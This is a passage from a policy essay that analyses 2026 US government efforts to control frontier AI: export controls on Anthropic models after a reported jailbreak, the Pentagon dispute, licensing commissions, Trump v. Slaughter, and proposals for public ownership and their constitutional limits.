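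Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, and that the government's store of model details could attract attackers. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the center's Kristian Stout welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that reviews based on secret benchmarks could become de facto gatekeeping that favours established companies.

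Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the dispute to a reported warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought a narrow jailbreak did not justify pulling them. After the letter arrived, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not identify foreign users in real time.

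White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, the department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls completely on June 30, and on July 1 Bove (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. By then Anthropic had blocked the particular jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company broke its commitments.

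On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Conner's August paper for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The think tank is left of centre and Conner is a harsh critic of the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Their description fits companies' behaviour better than it fits the law. A company that ignored the voluntary framework would break no rule, though it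 might receive a letter like Anthropic's. Conner's inference that this threat explains OpenAI's cooperation is plausible, but Just Security observes that companies often sign up to voluntary rules for their own reasons.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October Conner listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

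### Notice, reasons and appeal

The letter to Anthropic had a weak legal basis. Under its export rules, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department often did this for chip shipments to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but used it to restrict almost all foreigners.

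The Commerce Department also had to treat access as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules may count that as an export to the foreigner's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can ask a model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues against this, because the same rules do not count object code as such a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

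A statutory commission could have taken the same models off the market, but by a different route.

| | Executive control in 2026 | A commission like the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A confidential letter without warning; a framework outsiders cannot read | Published rules, usually after public comment |
| Reasons | No official public explanation of the letter; a classified threshold | A written decision based on evidence, with secret parts withheld |
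| Appeal | Export law exempts the department from most ordinary judicial review | A hearing at the agency, then a federal appeals court |
| Independence | Cabinet members and White House staff decide | Commissioners decide, but the president can dismiss them |

The right to appeal would probably have made the most difference to Anthropic, which had to negotiate with the officials who had restricted its models. At first they demanded perfect safeguards, which the company might never have been able to provide. With a right to appeal, it could at least have asked a court to review that demand. Courts usually strike down an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence, and a demand for perfect safeguards could well fail that test.

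A commission would still keep some information secret, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. It could also cause new delays. The 1954 Act gives a hearing to any person whose interests a reactor licence may affect, which in practice often means people who live nearby. Almost anybody could claim that a frontier model affects them. If Congress copied that provision without narrowing it, rivals and campaign groups could contest every release.

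Conner proposes something between the two systems. Congress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but the executive branch would have to disclose the restriction, and the courts or Congress could overturn it. This would provide most of the procedural protection without a new agency, but it would not solve the problem of models released without being examined.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

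Congress protected the AEC's commissioners, and the members of many other agencies, from dismissal without good cause. The Supreme Court approved such protection in 1935. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), the decision also covers the NRC and FERC. A president can now dismiss their members for refusing an instruction.

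The Supreme Court kept for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors, by five votes to four, on the same day it ended that protection for members of other independent agencies, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's descent from the first national banks, a history that an AI commission could not invoke.

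This undermines ControlAI's plan more than its licensing rules suggest, because the plan relies on staggered terms and a balance between the parties. According to National Law Review, neither kind of requirement is likely to survive. Even if they did, a president could dismiss the members of the other party and leave their seats empty. Khanna has a similar problem, because an agency like the NRC would now also answer to the president, and he told the Bucks County Beacon that complete federal control made him nervous "just in case you have Donald Trump controlling all of it".

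A commission would still have some protection. The Senate would confirm its commissioners, courts could review its actions, and it would have to follow its published rules until it changed them, which is harder than changing a private framework. But Congress can no longer promise a commission much independence, so its main advantage over the arrangements of 2026 would be its procedures.

### Did licensing stop reactor building?

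Blake Scholl, who founded the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, opposes an NRC for AI because, he argues, nuclear licensing stopped the United States from building reactors. New orders did stop in the late 1970s, but the earlier boom also took place under federal licensing, so a licence requirement alone cannot explain the collapse. The timing also weakens the case against the NRC in particular, because utilities later cancelled even the reactors they had ordered in 1974, the year before it opened.

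A better version of Scholl's argument is that the rules became much stricter in the 1970s, and again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, until reactors cost too much. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in the journal Joule in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

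Regulation can raise soft costs too. When the rules changed during construction, engineers had to redraw their plans and crews had to redo finished work. The study therefore doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, but it is evidence against regulation being the only one. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that costs had risen much more slowly in many other countries, and had fallen in some. Those countries also license reactors, which suggests that costs depend more on how a government licenses them than on whether it does.

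The NRC's more recent decisions are a more direct test, because they show what utilities did once they had permission. In 2012 the commission licensed two pairs of reactors of the same design. The South Carolina pair's owners abandoned them half-built in 2017, after the main contractor went bankrupt. The Georgia pair opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Between 2015 and 2018 the NRC licensed new reactors at six other sites, and none has opened. Natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was growing slowly. The lack of a licence was clearly not the obstacle for these projects, although the cost of meeting the safety rules helped make the plants unattractive.

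Scholl's objection therefore exaggerates what licensing did to reactors, but delay could do more damage in AI. The NRC took almost four years to license the Georgia reactors, which may run for sixty years or more. A frontier model may lead the field for only a few months, so even a six-month review could use up most of its commercial life. The administration's twelve-day hold on GPT-5.6 was short by nuclear standards, but Altman still announced it as "bad news".

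Reactor builders suffered when the rules changed halfway through a project. An AI commission could limit similar harm by fixing its tests before a company starts training a model and applying stricter ones only to the next model, unless it finds a serious new danger. It would need that exception because developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it.

### Would the companies capture it?

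The second common objection is regulatory capture, which can happen without bribery. R Street Institute quotes Alfred Kahn's 1971 account, in which a commission responsible for an industry's performance must keep the companies healthy, and so comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". An AI commission would be vulnerable if Congress also asked it to keep America ahead of China, as de La Bruyère and Picarsic's reasoning implies, because it would then need the leading laboratories to succeed.

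ControlAI would fund the agency with fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does for some of its work. Fees would let the agency hire experts without waiting for Congress, but they would also put another pressure on it. If three or four companies paid for most of the budget, losing one would leave a large shortfall.

The objections from delay and capture are in tension, because a regulator that served its industry would be unlikely to stop it from building. They could both be true if slow, expensive licensing hurt newcomers more than established firms, which can afford lawyers and already have products on sale. Stout had this worry about Executive Order 14409, and a compute licence that covered 250 chips would put newcomers at a greater disadvantage.

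AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* describes executive orders of 2025 that put the NRC's rules under White House review and shortened its licensing timetable. They also directed it to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want more electricity for AI quickly. AI Now opposes these changes, but someone who blames the old NRC for the lack of reactors would probably welcome the faster timetable. Either way, the orders show that a president could loosen an AI commission's standards without asking Congress.

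A president could also use licences to influence what models say. R Street cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran and over comedians' jokes about the president. Conner, whose politics are very different, fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. He also imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model and denying it to the other. A statute could forbid the commission from considering a model's political views and require it to publish every condition it attached to a licence. Companies could then challenge an improper demand in court, if they were willing to sue the agency that would decide whether to license their next model.

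### How the law would limit a commission

Congress would have to create the licensing power. Mark and Scher find that no existing agency can control frontier models before they reach the market. The Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses the testing centre, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts would expect Congress to clearly authorise something as important as AI licensing. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress should plainly cover training, the publication of weights, and access to models over the internet, but it would not need to describe every rule.

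*Slaughter* may make judges even stricter about agency power. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known the president could control them, and that courts should use tools like the major questions doctrine to limit those powers. This is a problem for ControlAI's board, which would choose its own thresholds. A detailed statute would be safer in court but would go out of date sooner.

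The pace of rulemaking creates the same difficulty. Public comment on a complicated rule can take 180 days. The comment period and the two White House reviews together can take almost a year, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. Independent agencies used to avoid the White House reviews, but a president can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to submit to them. Congress could exempt the AI commission from the reviews or set a deadline too short for them. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", usually an emergency.

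These delays affect the rules more than individual licences. Once the commission had a set of tests, it could apply them to each new model without writing a new rule. But developers could build models that the tests no longer assessed adequately. Congress could let the commission change a test or threshold immediately for, say, six months while it completed the ordinary procedure. Companies could still challenge the temporary change.

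Due process is a smaller obstacle. The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's property, and a company usually has a stronger claim to keep a licence it already holds than to receive a new one. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a company gets a training licence, spends a billion dollars on a model, and then fails the tests for release, it will argue that the training licence entitled it to a release licence unless it broke a condition. The statute should make clear that a training licence entitles the company only to a fair review of the finished model.

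A licensing system could also restrict speech, even if it never covered research papers. Mark and Scher think courts would treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend than an order that stops a particular publication. The law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. An unpublished framework with a classified threshold lacks, at least, clear standards. Nobody knows yet whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building such protections into any licensing of weights either way.

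The tests could be challenged as restrictions on speech, because examiners judge many models by the text they produce. If a court decided that the tests restricted speech because of its content, the government would have to show that they went no further than a compelling interest required. Mark and Scher suggest basing the tests on the companies' own safety policies, which would help show that the tests were narrow. But this would also let the leading companies shape the standards that their competitors had to meet, and regulatory capture often begins this way.

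Congress could avoid many of these problems by requiring audits instead of licences. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Companies could release models without waiting for permission, but an auditor might not examine a dangerous model until months after the public had begun to use it.

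## Calls for public ownership in 2026

Licences and audits would leave AI companies with their present owners. State takeover became a subject of active debate in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its models on the government's terms. By the summer a senator had written a bill to take half of AI companies' shares, and by the autumn a columnist wanted to seize the companies outright. Charles Jennings, who had called for nationalization in 2023, was by then asking only for testing.

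### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get the software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

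Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law has not kept up, since the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

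Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, and Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead. Anthropic went to court, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The government never issued an order under the Act, but the threat changed how people in the industry talked. On a podcast quoted by Futurism, the journalist Kevin Roose worried that this was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", though he thought that unlikely on the current path. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June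 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that the government would nationalize their companies.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two kinds of power. The first is the power to issue priority orders, which move the government to the front of the queue. Agencies use it regularly, and nobody disputed it here. The second is the power to impose contracts and allocate supplies. It is much broader, because the president can attach whatever conditions to an allocation he thinks national defence requires, and it is mostly untested. Officials used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War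 and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

Hegseth's legal position depended on what he demanded. If he wanted the same model under a contract without the two restrictions, he could argue that this was an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had meant companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply, it would have said so clearly. Anthropic could also argue that its training choices are speech, but the law on that question is unsettled.

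Defying a formal order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. Many companies would give in earlier. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the dispute with Anthropic came to a head.

Title I lets the government place orders that a company cannot refuse, but it does not transfer ownership. The shareholders keep their shares, the company keeps its weights, and the government pays for what it orders. Title II of the original 1950 Act went further by allowing the president to requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let that title lapse on June 30, 1953 (Congressional Research Service testimony, 2025).

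Most of what remains is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding law signed in early September runs out the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would add five years. Without renewal, a president would lose the power to threaten AI companies in this way within days.

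### Senator Sanders's sovereign wealth fund

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced his plan in early June and released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable only in their own newly issued shares, which would go into a public fund.

The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This includes chip makers such as Nvidia as well as AI laboratories. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest, and only the AI business would owe the tax. That is very little time for a company like Google or Microsoft, whose AI runs inside most of its other products.

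An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. To pass one, it would need some private shareholders to vote with it or not vote, and small shareholders often don't vote.

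The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as in the 1946 Act. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* eleven days after Sanders released his text, and this limit on removal would probably now fail. A president could then dismiss the commissioners and put allies in charge of half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

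Sanders wants to slow AI down as well as share its profits. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The bill makes this difficult because it forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could stop a reckless decision at a single company, but if it made one laboratory pause, the others would carry on. Making them all pause would probably break the rule, so a general slowdown would need another law.

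The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders released it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Public shareholding had wider support. On June 5 President Trump told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies". *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a NOTUS report that officials had discussed a voluntary transfer of shares with AI executives, and that Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Fortune reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares towards Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies, by the Cato Institute's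 count.

### Half of the shares, or a third?

The summary that accompanied the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a tax "of 50 percent of their equity". Because companies would pay in new shares, that phrase has two possible meanings. Suppose a company has 18 billion shares. If it issued new ones equal to half of that number, the fund would own

9 ÷ (18 + 9) = 1/3 of the company.

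To give the fund half, the company would have to issue as many new shares as already exist:

18 ÷ (18 + 18) = 1/2.

The bill sets the tax at whatever amount leaves the Treasury with 50 per cent of all outstanding shares "immediately after the tax has been paid". Reason (2026) lists a 50 per cent tax and a 50 per cent government stake as separate measures, but companies would pay the tax by handing over the stake. The fund would also receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes.

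The levy is less of a one-time charge than its supporters suggest, because whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If a company raised $10 billion from new investors, its value would rise by about $10 billion, and the fund, which owns half, would gain $5 billion at the expense of the earlier private shareholders. AI companies raise enormous sums, and the bill taxes shares but not debt, so many would borrow instead. That would make them more likely to go bankrupt in a downturn.

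### What Anthropic would cost

Courts usually measure just compensation by what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the obvious starting point is its share price.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. They closed the first day 17 per cent higher, at about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the price on December 4 about 45 per cent above the offer price, or roughly $120. The company was therefore worth

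18 billion × $120 ≈ $2.17 trillion.

| | Public share of Anthropic | Value of that share | Cash the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase at market price | All | $2.17 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| Sanders levy as drafted | Half | $1.08 trillion | Nothing |
| Levy of new shares equal to half the old ones | A third | $0.72 trillion | Nothing |

The figures for the levy are based on the whole company keeping its current valuation. Investors would probably value it lower, because of the charge on future share issues and because half the directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

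Buying all of Anthropic would cost more than the 2025 federal deficit of about $1.8 trillion. If the government borrowed the money at 4 per cent, it would pay about $87 billion a year in interest. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in May. It may have grown quickly since, but most of it goes on running the business. The purchase price does not include OpenAI, Google's AI business or the data centres that Anthropic rents.

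The price would depend heavily on the valuation date. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a government that had bought it in November would have saved almost $700 billion. Officials could not lower the price by threatening to seize the company and waiting for its shares to fall, because courts generally disregard changes in value that the planned taking itself causes. Nor could they pay only for the equipment. After the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner was also entitled to payment for the value of its customer routes. Much of what investors are paying for at Anthropic is similarly intangible, and a good part of it depends on employees who could resign.

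The levy avoids the purchase price, but the dividend Sanders promises is harder to finance. His summary estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 per cent of it a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million people. But shares produce cash only when a company pays dividends or somebody sells them, and under the bill a payout need not involve selling any. To pay 5 per cent on the fund's half of the company, Anthropic would have to distribute about $54 billion a year to the fund and as much again to its private shareholders, which is more than twice its revenue in May. Profitable chip makers could contribute more, but in the early years the commission would probably have to sell shares or pay much less.

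### National laboratories after a crash

In August 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, that the government wait to nationalize the two companies until they were cheap. They argue that the companies may never earn enough to justify their valuations, because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months. The leading models are also much alike, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under the proposal, the government would "catch" the two companies if investors gave up on them.

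It would then split each one in two. Research and product development would become a public institution like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The computing centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices, like a city's water or electricity supply. The models would be open, and the laboratories would train them only on properly licensed data. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. They want no "golden parachute" for investors or executives, and would pay researchers on civil-service scales.

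Price is much less of a problem for this plan. In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid last and often get nothing, and the government could bid for the assets like anyone else. But creditors would be entitled to the proceeds, and Google or Microsoft might bid more. The government would also take on the running costs. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and a public laboratory that gave its models away would have less revenue than OpenAI does. Schneier and Sanders do not estimate how much money they would need from Congress.

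Civil-service pay could quickly drive most researchers out of the laboratories. The proposal accepts that dissatisfied researchers may leave, and assumes that few private employers could still pay them much more. That assumption would hold if the whole industry collapsed, but not if OpenAI failed and Google survived. The existing national laboratories avoid part of this problem because contractors run nearly all of them and do not use federal pay scales.

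The plan predates Anthropic's listing and dates from a time when AI shares were falling. By December investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and the crash described in the plan is now a long way off for that company. The plan is best read as preparation for a failure that may happen to one company and not another.

### Ackerman's confiscation and the Takings Clause

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants immediate public ownership of the AI companies, without compensation for their owners. His column appeared in Zeteo at the end of October 2026, and he reposted it on November 2 after some readers took it for a call to bail the companies out. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare", Ackerman (2026) replied that they hold a weapon of mass destruction and "should get nothing".

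Ackerman takes much of his evidence from the industry. One Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and another had resigned over the danger. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He treats that threshold as permission to harm up to 50 people. This is an unfair reading of the law, since a company would still be liable for smaller harms, but he has a point that Anthropic helped to choose the threshold at which regulators could block its models.

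The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation, is an obstacle for him. It makes no exception for owners who are rich, reckless or dangerous. If Congress confiscated Anthropic by statute, the shareholders could sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Judges would probably not undo the seizure, but they would order the government to pay the market value with interest, so the confiscation would amount to a purchase with delayed payment. Those owed money would include anyone who had bought Anthropic's shares on the open market since November.

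Ackerman's comparison with weapons could instead support a ban. Governments can often ban a dangerous activity without paying those who profit from it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas outlaw the making of alcohol without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. Congress might likewise forbid anyone to train or run models above some threshold. But Kansas did not take the brewery for its own use. A government that wants to use the models has to pay for them, and Congress accepted that obligation even for bomb material in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

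Senator Sanders's levy also takes property without paying for it, but it has a better chance in court because he wrote it as a tax. The Supreme Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that taxes are not takings. The companies would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. The levy looks similar because a company could pay it only by handing over half its shares, including their voting rights. Opponents would also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders presumably calls it an excise on AI "activity" for that reason. No court has ruled on a tax quite like this one.

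### Acting without Congress

Ackerman calls the Defense Production Act "the lever of victory". If a president tried to use it that way, the closest precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman's government left the companies' presidents in charge of daily operations and did not claim to own the mills, but the Supreme Court still ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

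Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence since. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Jackson put Truman in the weakest position, because Congress had provided other procedures for seizing property and Truman had not followed them. Justice William Douglas argued that a seizure creates a debt to the owners, and that because only Congress can pay it, only Congress can authorise the seizure.

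When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedures were too slow for the emergency. Congress let Title II lapse the following year, so a president today could not use it. Judges might well read the lapse as a decision against seizures. Title I would not replace it, because an order to take a whole company without payment would be hard to describe as a contract or an allocation.

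The Military Selective Service Act still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. It is unclear whether a data centre counts as a "plant" under the Act. Even if it does, the government must pay the owner rent and does not acquire title.

### How close each plan comes to the 1946 monopoly

| Question | Senator Sanders | Schneier and Sanders | Ackerman |
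|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technology? | A public fund holds half the shares; companies keep their weights and data centres | Public laboratories own the research; local or regional utilities own the computing | The state takes the companies |
| Who may build or run it? | Anyone, without a licence | Public laboratories, beside any private ones that survive | Confiscation alone does not settle this |
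| What is secret? | Nothing new; the commission publishes its votes | Very little, because the models are open | Confiscation alone does not settle this |
| Who decides? | Seven commissioners with half the votes, beside private shareholders | Public managers under Congress | The president, if he uses the Defense Production Act |
| What are the present owners paid? | Nothing, though they keep the other half | Whatever a failed company's assets fetch | Nothing |

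The plan to create national laboratories most resembles the 1946 system in form, because the state would own the places where researchers build the technology. But it would not ban private production or make information secret from the moment it is created, the two features that made the 1946 system a monopoly. Its models would be open, which is nearly the opposite of the secrecy section 10 required.

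Ackerman's proposal resembles the 1946 Act mostly in its rhetoric. He describes AI as a weapon too dangerous for private hands and mocks its executives as "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers". He wants the state to own everything, which brings him closer to the AEC than Senator Sanders is. But the 1946 monopoly rested on a statute and a promise of payment, and he rejects the payment. Confiscation alone would also not create a monopoly, because researchers could leave and start again with new investors unless Congress banned private AI training.

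Senator Sanders models his proposal on funds that invest oil money for the public, above all Alaska's, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. He hardly uses the atomic comparison. But Alaska built its fund from the revenues of a natural resource and did not take a half stake in the oil companies. His bill tries to address this difference by declaring AI "a public resource", because developers trained it on humanity's books, art, code and conversations.

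### Who should hold the power?

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, attacked the Sanders plan on June 5. He wrote that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He argued that conservatives who feared a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more, because it could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He blamed the plan's popularity on AI executives' years of predicting huge job losses. According to Ma, Sacks wrote that he could "almost support" the plan as a "stupidity tax".

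Supporters of public ownership answer that a few private owners already control AI and the public has no say. According to Sanders's summary, "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" will otherwise decide the future of AI, and the eight richest Americans, all with AI interests, have a combined wealth of more than $2.9 trillion. His proposed commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastation for millions of workers can hardly call partial nationalization unfair.

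The Pentagon dispute is good evidence for Sacks's position, although he was still working for the administration when it happened. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a private company with its own board. If federal commissioners whom the president could dismiss had held half of its votes, Anthropic would have found it much harder to keep refusing. But the company suffered for its refusal, which shows that the government can put heavy pressure on a company in which it owns no stake. The export order of June 2026 showed this again.

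The advocates are right that private owners are poorly accountable, but the bill would give much of the owners' power to whoever controls the commission, and since *Slaughter* that is likely to be the president. Sanders could meet part of Sacks's objection by giving the fund non-voting shares. Americans would receive the same dividends, and no administration could use the shares to influence a model's output or whom it is used to monitor. But the fund would then lose the power to block harmful decisions, which Sanders considers one of the bill's main purposes, and he would have to seek that power through ordinary regulation.

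Some socialists think the argument over ownership overlooks AI's effect on workers. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI "a weapon of class war from above" that cheapens labour no matter who owns it. Sanders's bill reserves one seat on the commission for a labour representative and makes worker welfare a goal. But it would also pay every household a dividend that grows with the value of AI companies, and that value depends partly on how many workers their customers can replace.

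## Does the nuclear comparison support such a law?

Congress could make the 1946 Act as strict as it did because a bomb needed a scarce material, the government already owned nearly all of that material in the country, and no other nation had a bomb. Frontier AI differs in each respect, though several of the nuclear specialists who point this out still accept part of the comparison. More than 60 people from government, industry and research discussed the comparison at a roundtable in Washington in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy "informative and incomplete".

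### Plutonium, chips and files

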